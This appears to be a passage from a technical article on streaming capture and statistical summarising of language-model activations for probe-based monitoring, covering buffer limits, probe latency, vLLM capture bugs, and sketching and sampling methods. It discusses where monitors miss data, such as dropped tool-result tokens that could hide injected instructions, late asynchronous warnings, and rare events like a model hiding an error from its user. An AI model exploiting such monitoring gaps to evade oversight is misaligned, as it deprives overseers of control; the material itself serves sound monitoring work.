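Prefill on Kimi K2 Thinking produces 12.2 GB of activations a second if the analyst captures every layer. If a drive writes 5 GB a second, the remaining 7.2 GB a second accumulates in the buffer, which fills in 0.28 seconds if it holds 2 GB and 2.8 seconds if it holds 20 GB. Once the buffer is full, the system has to drop data or slow the model down.

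*Undercurrent* tested both choices on a laptop running GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Generating a token took about 47 milliseconds. The probe was deliberately slow, taking 100 milliseconds per activation, and its queue could hold four activations. Each run offered the probe 1,008 activations.

| When the queue is full | Processed | Lost | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | – | 21.3 |
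| Drop the oldest | 479 | 529 | 20.6 |
| Drop the newest | 503 | 505 | 19.7 |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 0 | 9.9 |

The losses are as expected, because a probe that needs 100 milliseconds per token can keep up with only about 47% of tokens that arrive every 47 milliseconds. Making the model wait for the probe prevented the losses but cut throughput by 53%.

The two ways of dropping look almost the same here because the tokens arrived at a steady pace, but they would differ in a burst. If a tool returned 8,000 tokens, prefill would deliver them almost at once to a queue with room for 32, *Undercurrent*'s default. Dropping the newest tokens would keep roughly the first 32, and dropping the oldest would keep roughly the last 32. Either way, the probe would miss nearly all of the text, which matters because attackers often hide instructions in tool results. Uneven losses can also bias any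 statistic computed from the remaining activations.

With DMI-Lib, the analyst can reduce the load before any data is dropped by disabling capture points, which removes their copy operations from the CUDA graph. If the buffer still fills, DMI-Lib pauses the model by default until the buffer drains. It can instead drop whole requests and keep every token of the others. In an overloaded test, dropping requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

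Dropping whole requests suits short chats, where each surviving record is complete, but it can leave gaps in the record of a long agent run, which consists of many requests. One of DMI-Lib's rules drops the most recently added requests first, so an agent that has worked for three hours could lose its latest step. Another rule protects requests with chosen identifiers. An analyst following one run should use that rule and log any losses, because a running mean doesn't show whether data is missing.

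### Inline and asynchronous reading

A probe can run inline, so that the model waits for its score, or asynchronously, while the model carries on. *Undercurrent* estimates the delay that inline probes add to each decode step as

added time ≈ activations read per step × (time to copy one + time to score one)

summed over the probes. On the laptop, a small neural-network probe took 160 microseconds per activation, so eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds, or 2.7% of the 47-millisecond step. GPUs leave much less room. Yu and colleagues measured 4.5 milliseconds per token for Qwen3-4B on a lightly loaded server, and the same 1.28 milliseconds would be 28% of that.

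Asynchronous probes add no such delay, but their scores come late. In the slow-probe test, up to four activations were waiting and the probe took 100 milliseconds to process each one, so a warning could come about 0.4 seconds after the token that caused it. By then the model had written eight or nine more tokens. An auditor can accept this delay, but an operator who wants to stop a harmful command may find that the agent has already sent it.

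Inline reading does not guarantee an immediate stop either. vLLM schedules a whole pass before it checks for cancelled requests, so *Undercurrent* warns users to expect at least one extra token, and a few more under heavy load. If vLLM runs in a separate process, the scores can arrive another step late. A probe that makes vLLM wait also delays every other request in the batch.

LMSM separates generating text from releasing it. It currently holds the whole answer until generation ends, then sends either the answer or a refusal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a streaming version could hold each token only until the checks that cover it have finished. An operator could also hold each tool call until its checks finish, so that the model can keep generating without any unchecked output leaving the server.

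### Errors that still produce numbers

The most dangerous capture errors cause no crash. The tensor has the right shape, the probe returns a score, and the score is wrong.

A simple hook can save the wrong activation in vLLM because of how vLLM adds up the residual stream. In models of the Llama family, a layer returns the stream and its MLP output separately, and the next layer adds them as part of another operation, which saves time. If the stream holds (10, −4) and the MLP output is (0.5, 1), the correct activation is their sum, (10.5, −3), but a simple hook takes the first item that the layer returns and saves (0.5, 1). *VERS* (2026), which edits activations in a Qwen model, also found the two parts separate in vLLM and works on their sum. The hook has to make its own copy of that sum straight away, because vLLM soon overwrites both parts.

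*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes example code that follows this pattern. The code attaches a hook to a Llama layer in vLLM and keeps the first item of the layer's output. It then takes the last row of the tensor as the last token of the prompt, which is correct only if no other request is running. It is unclear whether the paper's results came from this code, but anyone who copies it could make both mistakes.

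*Undercurrent* catches the first mistake with an equivalence test. The test uses two tiny models with random weights: a Llama, which returns the parts separately, and a GPT-2, which returns a single tensor. It runs each model in both vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, with the same prompt and always choosing the most likely token. The activations from the first and last layers must match at every token, with a relative error of at most 0.001. In the example above, the difference between the wrong vector and the right one is (10, −4), which has length 10.8. The right vector has length 10.9, so the relative error is 0.99, nearly a thousand times the limit. Random weights are enough because the test only checks whether the two programs give the same activations for the same model.

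The test uses 32-bit numbers. At 16 bits, rounding alone could exceed the limit, so an analyst repeating the test on a production model would need a looser limit. The test also sends one request at a time, so it cannot detect rows mixed up between requests. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues submitted 852 prompts twice each while requests constantly joined and left the batch. With vLLM in a mode that makes results independent of the batch, the two copies received the same decision in all 5,964 pairs across their tests. In the normal mode, 0.8–6.3% of pairs differed even though no data had crossed between requests, so a mismatch in that mode does not prove that the rows are wrong.

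With several GPUs, the correct way to combine the captures depends on where the hook sits. After the GPUs have merged their results, each holds an identical copy, and the analyst should keep only one. vLLM-Lens records only on the first GPU for this reason, and Goodfire placed its capture just after the merge. If the analyst keeps the copies from all of eight GPUs, a mean stays correct, but a count of alarms is eight times too high and the sample looks eight times larger than it is. Each GPU holds the queries and keys for only its own attention heads, so the analyst has to join them. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes saving both halves from two GPUs and joining them afterwards. Just before a merge, each GPU holds part of a sum, and the analyst has to add the parts.

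A capture can also fail to run. Tools that work with CUDA graphs often write to the same memory location at every pass, so the previous pass's activations are still there when a capture fails. LMSM writes the pass number next to the data and checks it before computing a score. Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed captures or single observations from 416 requests, and LMSM detected all of them.

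A hook can change the model's output. Engines often merge neighbouring operations so that intermediate results stay in 32-bit form. Copying one of these results forces the engine to write it to memory in 16 bits and read it back, which rounds it. Yu and colleagues checked their capture points on the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Most of them, including all those on the residual stream, left the output identical to the last bit, but capturing queries and keys at 16 bits changed it slightly.

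The saved activations still accurately record the run that produced them. But comparing that run with one that had no hooks can be a problem, because the two texts may diverge. A quick check is to generate text from the same prompt with and without the hooks, always choosing the most likely token and keeping the batch the same, and see whether the outputs match. Blum and colleagues report that OrigaMI's output matched plain vLLM's token for token when no method was steering the model.

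## Computing means, variances, directions and quantiles one token at a time

Once the capture system delivers correctly labelled activations, the analyst has to decide whether the running state should hold more than a mean, such as how widely the activations spread, which directions they vary in most, or how often a feature is active. For one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a width of 7,168, the running state can take from 57 KB to 205 MB in 32-bit numbers, depending on what it holds.

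### Mean and variance

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. Each new token moves the mean, so an analyst who simply adds up squared distances as tokens arrive will have measured the early ones from the wrong place. Welford's method, published in 1962, corrects for this. Its running state is the count *n*, the mean, and *S*, the sum of squared distances from the current mean. When a new value *x* arrives, the mean moves by (*x* − old mean) / *n*, as in any running mean, and *S* grows:

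new *S* = old *S* + (*x* − old mean) × (*x* − new mean)

The table works through the values 4, 7, 13 and 16.

| New value | Distance from old mean | New mean | Distance from new mean | New *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 4 | – | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 + 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |
| 13 | 7.5 | 8 | 5 | 4.5 + 7.5 × 5 = 42 |
| 16 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 42 + 8 × 6 = 90 |

The final distances from the mean are −6, −3, 3 and 6, and their squares do add up to 90. The variance is 90 / 4 = 22.5. If the four values are a sample from a larger set, the usual estimate divides by *n* − 1 instead and gives 30. For activations, the mean and *S* are vectors, so the running state takes 57 KB per layer, or 3.5 MB for all 61 layers.

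Many textbooks give a shortcut for the variance, which is to subtract the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. It needs only two running totals and is correct in exact arithmetic, but it can fail badly on a computer. Adding 40,000 to each of the four values leaves the variance at 22.5. The mean of the squares is now 1,600,800,122.5 and the square of the mean is 1,600,800,100. Near 1.6 billion, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 128 apart. If the computer rounds after every step, it gets 1,600,800,000 for the first and 1,600,800,128 for the second, which makes the variance −128. Welford's method gets exactly 22.5, because it only multiplies small distances.

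*Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance* (Chan, Golub and LeVeque, 1983) compares worst-case errors using κ, which is roughly the mean divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Leaving out small constants, the relative error is at most *n*κ²*u* for the shortcut and *n*κ*u* for Welford's method, where *u* is the relative rounding error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. In the example, κ is about 8,400, so the bounds are 1,700% for the shortcut and 0.2% for Welford's method.

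Both bounds grow with the number of tokens. At a million tokens and κ = 10, Welford's bound is 60%, although the actual error is usually far smaller because many rounding errors cancel. An analyst can avoid most of this growth by summarising short blocks of tokens separately and combining the summaries.

### Merging and weighting

To combine blocks, the analyst needs a rule for merging two running states. Chan, Golub and LeVeque (1979), in *Updating Formulae and a Pairwise Algorithm for Computing Sample Variances*, give one. For blocks *a* and *b*, with *n* = *n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ and *d* = meanᵦ − meanₐ, it amounts to

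mean = meanₐ + *d* × *n*ᵦ / *n*

*S* = *S*ₐ + *S*ᵦ + *d*² × *n*ₐ*n*ᵦ / *n*

Splitting the example into (4, 7) and (13, 16) gives blocks with means of 5.5 and 14.5, each with an *S* of 4.5. The merged *S* is 4.5 + 4.5 + 9² × 4/4 = 90, as before.

The rule also works across GPUs. An agent's requests may run on different servers, each with its own running state. The analyst can merge these states at the end in any order, provided that no two cover the same tokens.

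Merging blocks of equal size in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, keeps rounding errors low. In the 1979 tests, on 1,024 numbers with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the shortcut gave no correct digits of the variance, a close relative of Welford's method gave 3.6 on average, and pairwise merging gave 5.9. For a million tokens, pairwise merging stores about 20 partial results at a time, which take up a little over 1 MB per layer.

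The last term of the merge rule is easy to get wrong. *Running Statistics for Pytorch* (2021) introduces a module of one-pass statistics for GPUs. Its example adds 3, 4, 5 and 6, then 1, 2 and 3, and prints a variance of 1.49 instead of the correct 2.95. The code, which davidbau shares as *Running stats objects for pytorch*, multiplies *d* by *n*ᵦ/*n* before squaring it and then multiplies by *n*ᵦ/*n* again, so the term is too small. The error is largest when tokens arrive one at a time, as in decoding, where the code would return 2.8 instead of 30 for the values 4, 7, 13 and 16. The module's covariance class uses a different update and gives the right variance.

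To follow recent tokens more closely than old ones, the analyst can replace 1/*n* in the mean's update with a constant α. The weighted formulas in the numerical library from NAG then reduce to

new mean = old mean + α × (*x* − old mean)

new variance = (1 − α) × (old variance + α × (*x* − old mean)²)

Each new token multiplies the weights of all earlier tokens by 1 − α, so at α = 0.001 a token's weight halves about every 693 tokens. Memory use is unchanged, and the result is exact for those weights, but no formula gives the right α, which depends on how quickly the activations drift.

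### Why accumulators need more precision than activations

Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same range as a 32-bit float but only eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number between 128 and 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512.

A running total in bfloat16 that adds ones stops growing at 256. The next sum, 257, lies halfway between the neighbouring bfloat16 values 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 256. In *portable*, a proposed fix to ExecuTorch (PyTorch's software for running models on small devices), vacu9708 (2026) reports that the mean of 512 ones came out as 0.5 as a result.

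Welford's update has the same weakness. Suppose the mean is stored in bfloat16 and equals 1 after 255 tokens, and every later value is 2. The update for token *n* should add 1/*n*, but this is at most half the gap between 1 and the next bfloat16 number, so the mean is rounded back to 1 each time.

PyTorch's ordinary sum avoids the problem within a single call because operations on 16-bit numbers typically accumulate in 32 bits, according to a reply in the forum thread *Summation bfloat16*. But a total that the analyst stores in bfloat16 between calls still has the problem. The accumulators in davidbau's module take the data type of their input, so bfloat16 activations produce bfloat16 accumulators unless the analyst converts the activations first.

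Conversion is less of a burden for matrix products. *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (Henry, Tang and Heinecke, 2019) describes hardware that multiplies in low precision and accumulates in higher precision. The product of two bfloat16 numbers has at most 16 significant binary digits, so it fits in a 32-bit accumulator without rounding.

A 32-bit floating-point sum of ones stops growing at 16,777,216. A persistent agent could process more tokens than that, so token counts should be stored as 64-bit integers. The other common 16-bit format, float16, has finer steps than bfloat16 but a much smaller range, ending near 65,500. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded this range and became infinite. Squares overflow for any activation with a magnitude of 256 or more. One infinite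 value makes a running mean useless for the rest of the run, so the analyst should check for infinite values before each update.

### A few enormous activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few activations in many language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always appeared in the same two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they appeared only at the first token, whereas in Mixtral-8x7B they also appeared at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

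One such value can dominate a long run's statistics. Suppose a coordinate equals 2,557 at the first token, its average there in LLaMA2-7B, and afterwards varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 1,000 tokens, the running mean is about 2.6 and the standard deviation is 81. After a million tokens, the mean has fallen to 0.003, but the standard deviation is still 2.6, nearly nine times that of the tokens after the first.

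An exponentially weighted mean that starts from the first token does worse at first. With α = 0.001, the first token still has a weight of 0.7% after 5,000 more tokens and contributes 17 to the mean. Another common trick, subtracting the first value from all the others before using the shortcut formula, also fails on this coordinate. Chan and colleagues caution that it may not work when a stream opens with unusual values.

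With prefix caching, the hook doesn't run on the first token if it is already in the cache, so two runs on the same text can give very different variances.

The analyst can keep two running states, one for tokens with massive values and one for the rest, and the merge rule still recovers the overall mean and variance exactly. Sun and colleagues loosely define a massive value as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. The state for the massive tokens will probably carry little information about the text, because the model needs these values but uses them as constants. When Sun and colleagues fixed the massive values in LLaMA2-7B at their averages, its accuracy on a set of standard tests stayed at 68.9%, but it fell to 36.8% when they set the values to zero.

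Later work suggests that their positions are predictable within a model. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace them to a single coordinate in the input to one MLP, fixed for each model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which draws mainly on Llama and Qwen models, finds that the ratios between the large coordinates are almost fixed.

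The size of the problem depends on the architecture. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares models with and without gated attention, which scales down attention's output where it is not needed. The largest value was 17,536 without the gate and 378 with it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses small pilot models, in which gating cut the average largest value only from 74.9 to 36.2. A short test run that records the largest magnitude at each position will show whether a particular model needs the second running state.

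### How much a million tokens are worth

Neighbouring tokens often belong to the same sentence and subject, so their activations tend to be similar. The mean over a run still describes that run exactly. But an analyst who uses it to predict other runs, or to decide whether two parts of a run really differ, has less evidence than the same number of independent samples would provide.

The effective sample size is the number of independent tokens that would give an equally precise mean:

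effective size = *n* / (1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between values one token apart, ρ₂ between values two tokens apart, and so on. If the correlation shrinks by a constant factor ρ with each step, the formula becomes approximately *n* × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.9, a million tokens estimate the mean about as precisely as 53,000 independent ones (1,000,000 × 0.1 / 1.9). With ρ = 0.99, the equivalent number is about 5,000. The uncertainty of a mean shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so treating the million tokens as independent would make the error bars 4.4 times too narrow when ρ = 0.9 and 14 times too narrow when ρ = 0.99.

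Real correlations rarely follow such a simple pattern, because a topic can last for thousands of tokens. Block means give a one-pass estimate without assuming any such pattern. The analyst cuts the run into blocks of, say, 1,000 tokens and keeps a second Welford state for the blocks' means. If single tokens have a variance of 4 and the block means have a variance of 0.04, averaging a block is as precise as averaging 4 / 0.04 = 100 independent tokens. The estimate is a heuristic. Blocks shorter than the topics in the text lead to an overestimate of the number of independent tokens, while long blocks leave few means from which to estimate the variance.

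### The covariance matrix and its main directions

The covariance matrix records how each pair of coordinates varies together, which separate variances don't show. An analyst can use it to find the main directions, those along which activations vary most. The vector form of Welford's method updates it one token at a time. For each new activation *x*, the analyst multiplies every coordinate of (*x* − old mean) by every coordinate of (*x* − new mean) and adds each product to the matching entry in a running table.

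The result is exact apart from rounding, but the matrix has 7,168 × 7,168 entries and takes 205 MB. All 61 layers would need 12.5 GB of GPU memory that the KV cache could otherwise use. Each token also requires 51 million multiplications per layer, which over all layers is about a tenth of the model's computation for that token. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing and updating only half of it can halve both the memory and the multiplications.

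Oja's rule, from 1982, finds the top direction without the matrix. It keeps a single vector *w* of length 1 and nudges it towards each new activation in proportion to how strongly the two already align:

*w* ← *w* + η × (*x* · *w*) × *x*, then rescale *w* to length 1

In two dimensions, let *w* = (0.6, 0.8), *x* = (2, 0) and the step size η = 0.1. Then *x* · *w* = 1.2, the update adds (0.24, 0), and rescaling gives (0.72, 0.69), which is closer to the direction of *x*. Over many updates, *w* turns towards the line along which the activations vary most, or moves about at random if they have no preferred direction. The analyst should first subtract the mean from each activation, or *w* may end up pointing at the mean. To find 16 directions, the analyst keeps 16 vectors, or 459 KB, and makes them perpendicular again after each update.

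*Streaming PCA* (2016) proves that Oja's rule can nearly match the accuracy of computing the full matrix, and *Streaming k-PCA* (2021) extends this to several directions after an initial settling period. The 2016 proof assumes that samples are independent, but tokens are not. *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Streaming r-PCA* (2026) says that key questions about the best achievable accuracy and the size of the uncertainty are open even in the standard setting.

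Choosing the step size for Oja's rule is another difficulty. *AIM-ZO* (2026) applied the rule to activations from Qwen3-4B and OPT-2.7B during fine-tuning, and the best step size varied by layer. On independent batches, the rule's directions did better than directions computed from the current batch alone in five of the six layers measured, and worse in an early layer of Qwen3-4B. For activations, Oja's rule is therefore a heuristic that the analyst has to tune.

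### Frequent Directions

The Frequent Directions method keeps a small table, called a sketch, with ℓ rows that are each as wide as an activation (Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues, *Frequent Directions*, 2015). Its guarantee holds for any sequence of vectors, however correlated. In the form given by *Efficient Multinomial Logistic Bandit via Frequent Directions* (2026), each update has three steps.

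1. Add the new activation as an extra row.
2. Rotate the rows, using a standard operation called singular value decomposition, so that they become perpendicular. This preserves the total squared length along every direction.
3. Subtract the smallest row's squared length from the squared length of every row. The smallest row becomes zero, and its place is free for the next activation.

Suppose rotating a two-row sketch together with a new activation gives rows with squared lengths of 100, 36 and 4. Subtracting the smallest, 4, from each leaves a new sketch whose two rows have squared lengths of 96 and 32. New activations add more to frequently recurring directions than the subtractions remove, so these directions stay in the sketch while rare ones disappear.

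Write *A* for the table of all *n* activations and *B* for the sketch. For any direction *v* of length 1, the energy of *A* along *v* is the sum of the squared positions of the activations along *v*, written ‖*Av*‖². Ghashami and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ ‖*Av*‖² − ‖*Bv*‖² ≤ (energy outside the best *k* directions) / (ℓ − *k*)

for every *k* smaller than ℓ. The sketch never overstates the energy along a direction, and the most it can understate it by depends on what the best *k* directions leave over. With 256 rows, if the best 56 directions hold 90% of the total energy, the error is at most 10% / 200, or 0.05% of the total.

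A 256-row sketch takes 256 × 7,168 × 4 bytes = 7.3 MB, 1/28 the size of the covariance matrix. Decomposing the sketch at every token would be slow, so practical versions hold twice as many rows. *AeroSketch* (2026) describes one that shrinks the sketch only when all 2ℓ rows are full. In this example, the sketch has 512 rows, takes 14.7 MB and shrinks about once every 256 tokens. Sketches from different servers can be merged by stacking their rows and shrinking the result, with the same guarantee.

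Massive activations distort the sketch less than they distort a variance. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the squares of the four largest values sum to 10 million. If ordinary coordinates are around 0.3, that equals the total energy (sum of squares) of about 27,000 ordinary tokens. But the massive coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to each other, so they lie along very few directions and occupy only a few rows of the sketch. Setting *k* = 2 removes most of their energy from the bound.

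The method measures energy from zero, so it counts the mean as well as the variation around it. An analyst who also keeps a running mean can estimate the variance along *v* as ‖*Bv*‖² / *n* − (mean · *v*)². This reintroduces the subtraction that made the shortcut formula inaccurate, so the estimate may be negative for directions with little variance.

In continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks, *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) found that Frequent Directions and a full covariance matrix each captured 99.97% of the energy that the best directions could hold, while Oja's rule captured 95.8%. A version of Frequent Directions that gradually discounts old data followed a changing stream about as well as the full matrix did, but the vectors were only 60 numbers long.

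### Quantiles

A quantile is the value at a given position in sorted order. The median has half of the values below it, and the 99th percentile has 99%. Quantiles are useful for probe scores because one very large value barely changes them, but finding them exactly in a single pass requires storing nearly every score.

*Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams* (Karnin, Lang and Liberty, 2016) introduced the KLL sketch, which keeps a weighted sample of the scores. Scores enter a buffer. When it fills, the algorithm sorts it, randomly chooses the first or second score as a starting point, and keeps every second score from there. It moves the kept scores to another buffer and doubles their weight. The algorithm does the same with that buffer when it fills.

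Suppose the buffer holds 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 15. The algorithm keeps either 1, 4, 7 and 12 or 3, 6, 9 and 15, and counts each kept score twice. Four of the original scores are at most 6, and both choices give four. Five are at most 7, but the first choice gives six and the second gives four. The errors are equally likely in either direction, so they tend to cancel over many rounds.

With probability 1 − δ, the sketch gives the rank of a value (the number of scores at or below it) to within ε*n*, where *n* is the total number of scores, regardless of the order in which they arrive. Its memory is proportional to (1/ε) × log log(1/δ) and does not grow with the length of the run. With base-2 logarithms, reducing the chance of failure from 1 in 256 to 1 in 65,536 raises the log log(1/δ) factor only from 3 to 4. The version that supports merging squares this factor.

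The guarantee limits the error in rank but not in value. With ε = 0.1% and a million scores, the reported median lies between the 499,000th and 501,000th scores. An error of 1,000 ranks is acceptable for a median but far too large for the 99.99th percentile, which has only 100 scores above it. *The Expiration Streaming Model* (2025) describes sketches whose error is a fraction of the rank. If ranks are counted from the top and the error is 1%, such a sketch would misplace the 100th-highest score by at most one position, though it needs somewhat more memory as the run grows.

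Quantile sketches suit a few scores better than whole activations, because each coordinate needs its own sketch. By default, each sketch in davidbau's module starts with room for 6,144 values. That takes 25 KB for one probe score and 176 MB for 7,168 coordinates, which is almost as much as the covariance matrix.

### Counting features

An analyst with an SAE may want to know which features were active most often. Exact counts for a dictionary of 163,840 features take only 1.3 MB, with one 64-bit counter per feature. Counting pairs of features that are active together is harder, because there are 13 billion possible pairs.

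The Misra–Gries algorithm finds the common items in a stream using ℓ counters. Ghashami and colleagues extended this algorithm from items to directions to get their method. For each item, the algorithm adds one to the item's counter, or to a counter at zero if the item doesn't have one yet. Whenever all ℓ counters are above zero, it subtracts the smallest count from each, which returns at least one to zero. With three counters and the stream A, A, B, A, C, the counts reach 3, 1 and 1, and the subtraction leaves 2, 0 and 0. The algorithm therefore reports that A occurred twice, although it occurred three times.

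Each subtraction removes ℓ counts at once, so there can be at most *n*/ℓ subtractions. A reported count is therefore never too high, and it is too low by at most *n*/ℓ. If 50 features are active at each token, every token contributes 1,225 pairs, and a million tokens contribute 1.2 billion. A million counters, which take at least 12 MB, would be enough to find every pair that occurs at more than 1,225 tokens, or 0.12% of the run.

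### Guarantees and existing uses

The table gives the memory for one layer of width 7,168, or for one stream of scores or pairs.

| Summary | Memory | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 57 KB | Exact, apart from rounding |
| Exponentially weighted mean and variance | 57 KB | Exact for the chosen α |
| Covariance matrix | 205 MB | Exact, apart from rounding |
| Frequent Directions, 256 rows | 7.3 MB, or 14.7 MB for the faster version | Bounded error in every direction |
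| KLL sketch of one score | From 25 KB | Rank within ε*n*, with probability 1 − δ |
| Misra–Gries, a million counters | At least 12 MB | Count too low by at most *n*/ℓ |
| Oja's rule, 16 directions | 459 KB | Heuristic for correlated tokens |
| Effective sample size from block means | About 86 KB extra | Heuristic |

Little published work seems to use matrix sketches to interpret a language model's activations. The closest recent papers have other aims. *Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring* (2025) keeps exponentially weighted sketches of layer activations to monitor a network during training, and reports using 93–99% less memory than storing the history would. *SketchSSM* (2026) sketches the fixed-size state of models with recurrent layers to speed up text generation. *AIM-ZO* uses Oja's rule to fine-tune models with fewer resources.

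An analyst who sketches activations can therefore rely on the general guarantees but has few results from comparable models. A practical direct check is to compute both the sketch and the full covariance matrix on one layer for 100,000 tokens and compare the directions they give.

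## Choosing which tokens to keep in full

With means, sketches and counts, an analyst can answer only questions chosen before the run. Testing a later hypothesis usually requires some raw activations. Duffield, Lund and Thorup give an example from internet traffic in *Priority sampling estimating arbitrary subset sums*. Engineers can't store a record of every transfer. They could keep counters instead, such as bytes per customer, but nobody had a counter for the Slammer worm when it began to spread. The worm turned out to have a simple signature, packets of 404 bytes sent to port 1434, so anyone with a database of sampled records could search for it and reconstruct the worm's history.

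An analyst can also run a new probe on saved activations months later. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the activations for 10,000 tokens at all 61 layers take up 8.7 GB, or 1% of the full trace of a million-token run. The analyst has to decide which 1% to keep, and can recover the rest only by replay.

### Reservoir sampling

Keeping every hundredth token is simple, but the number kept grows with the length of the run. Reservoir sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, *k*, chosen at random, and works even when the run's length isn't known in advance.

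1. Save the activations of the first *k* tokens in *k* numbered slots.
2. When token *n* arrives, draw a random whole number *j* from 1 to *n*.
3. If *j* is at most *k*, overwrite slot *j* with the new token. Otherwise discard the new token.

Two lines show that every token has the same chance of being in the reservoir:

token *n* enters with probability *k*/*n*

an earlier token was there with probability *k*/(*n* − 1) and loses its slot with probability 1/*n*, which leaves *k*/(*n* − 1) × (*n* − 1)/*n* = *k*/*n*

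With *k* = 10,000, each token has exactly a 1% chance of being in the sample after a million tokens. The sample is also valid at every earlier point, so the analyst can examine it while the run continues.

The random draw in reservoir sampling doesn't depend on the activation, so the capture system can make it before the forward pass and copy only the chosen rows. With a reservoir of *k* = 10,000 rows and a run of *n* = 1,000,000 tokens, it copies about *k* + *k* × ln(*n*/*k*) = 56,000 rows, most of which it later overwrites.

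An equivalent method suits runs spread over several servers. Each token gets a random number, and the system keeps the *k* tokens with the smallest numbers. To merge two reservoirs, the analyst pools them and again keeps the *k* tokens with the smallest numbers. If the random number is a hash (a fixed scrambling) of the run's identifier and the token's position, every GPU picks the same tokens without communicating.

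### Why random samples miss rare events

Suppose that in a run of a million tokens, a model writes 20 tokens about hiding an error from its user. A random 1% sample has only an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including any of them, and when it does, it includes just one nine times out of ten. To raise the chance to 95%, the analyst would have to keep 14% of the run, or 122 GB of activations across all layers.

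Spacing the saved tokens evenly barely helps. Saving every hundredth token gives a 20% chance of including part of a 20-token event, though it always includes part of an event of 100 tokens or more. Saving 100 blocks of 100 consecutive tokens preserves more context around each token, but the chance of including part of a 20-token event falls to 1.2%.

Not finding a pattern in the sample is therefore weak evidence that it never occurs. If a pattern occurs at 300 of the million tokens, the sample will still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

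### Stratified sampling

If the analyst knows which parts of a run matter, stratified sampling can guarantee that the sample includes tokens from each. It divides the run into groups, called strata, and gives each group its own reservoir. The groups can be stretches of the run, turns of a conversation or tool calls.

A random 1% sample has a 13% chance of missing a 200-token error message entirely. If each tool call has its own reservoir of 100 slots, the analyst always gets 100 tokens from the message. A run with 90 tool calls then needs 9,000 slots. If the agent makes more calls than expected, the analyst can make room by randomly discarding half of each reservoir, because what remains is still a random sample.

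Stratifying by position matters less when the reservoir is large, because a plain reservoir of 10,000 tokens already holds about 100, give or take 10, from each hundredth of the run.

Stratified sampling gives tokens unequal chances of being kept, so a plain average over the sample is biased. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the bias by dividing each kept value by its token's chance of being kept. For example, suppose an analyst keeps 1% of ordinary tokens and 10% of tokens from tool results, and wants to know how often an SAE feature was active. Each ordinary token in the sample then gets a weight of 100, and each tool-result token a weight of 10.

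| Group | Tokens in run | Tokens kept | Active among those kept | Each stands for | Estimated active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 900,000 | 9,000 | 180 | 100 | 18,000 |
| Tool results | 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 |

In the sample, the feature was active at 3,180 of 19,000 tokens, or 16.7%. The weighted estimate is 48,000 of 1,000,000, or 4.8%.

The correction works because a token with value *x* and keeping probability *p* adds *x*/*p* if it is kept and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is *x*. *On the variance of subset sum estimation* calls this the Horvitz–Thompson estimate and notes that most known sampling schemes use it. The estimate is noisy when *p* is small. The variance of one token's contribution is *x*²(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 9*x*² when *p* is 10% and 99*x*² when *p* is 1%.

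### Weighted sampling

An analyst may want to favour tokens with high probe scores without ignoring the others. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) describes one method. Each token gets a weight *w* and a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and the reservoir keeps the tokens with the largest values of *u*^(1/*w*). If *u* is 0.5, this value is 0.5 for a token of weight 1 and 0.84 for a token of weight 4.

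However, the probabilities of keeping items aren't proportional to their weights. Efraimidis gives an example of choosing two items from four with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. Proportional probabilities would be 0.4 for each light item and 0.8 for the heavy one, but this method gives 0.433 and 0.7. An analyst who divided by 0.8 would underestimate the heavy item's contribution by an eighth.

Duffield and colleagues' priority sampling avoids this problem. Each token gets a priority *w*/*u*, where *w* is the token's weight and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each token. The reservoir keeps the *k* tokens with the highest priorities, and the analyst records τ, the highest priority among the tokens not kept. To estimate a total, the analyst multiplies each kept token's value by τ/*w*, or by 1 if *w* is larger than τ, and adds the results. The table shows an example with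 four tokens and a reservoir with two slots.

| Token | Weight | Random number | Priority | Result | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.5 | 16 | Kept | 1 token |
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | Dropped, sets τ | – |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | Kept | 2.5 tokens |
| D | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | Dropped | – |

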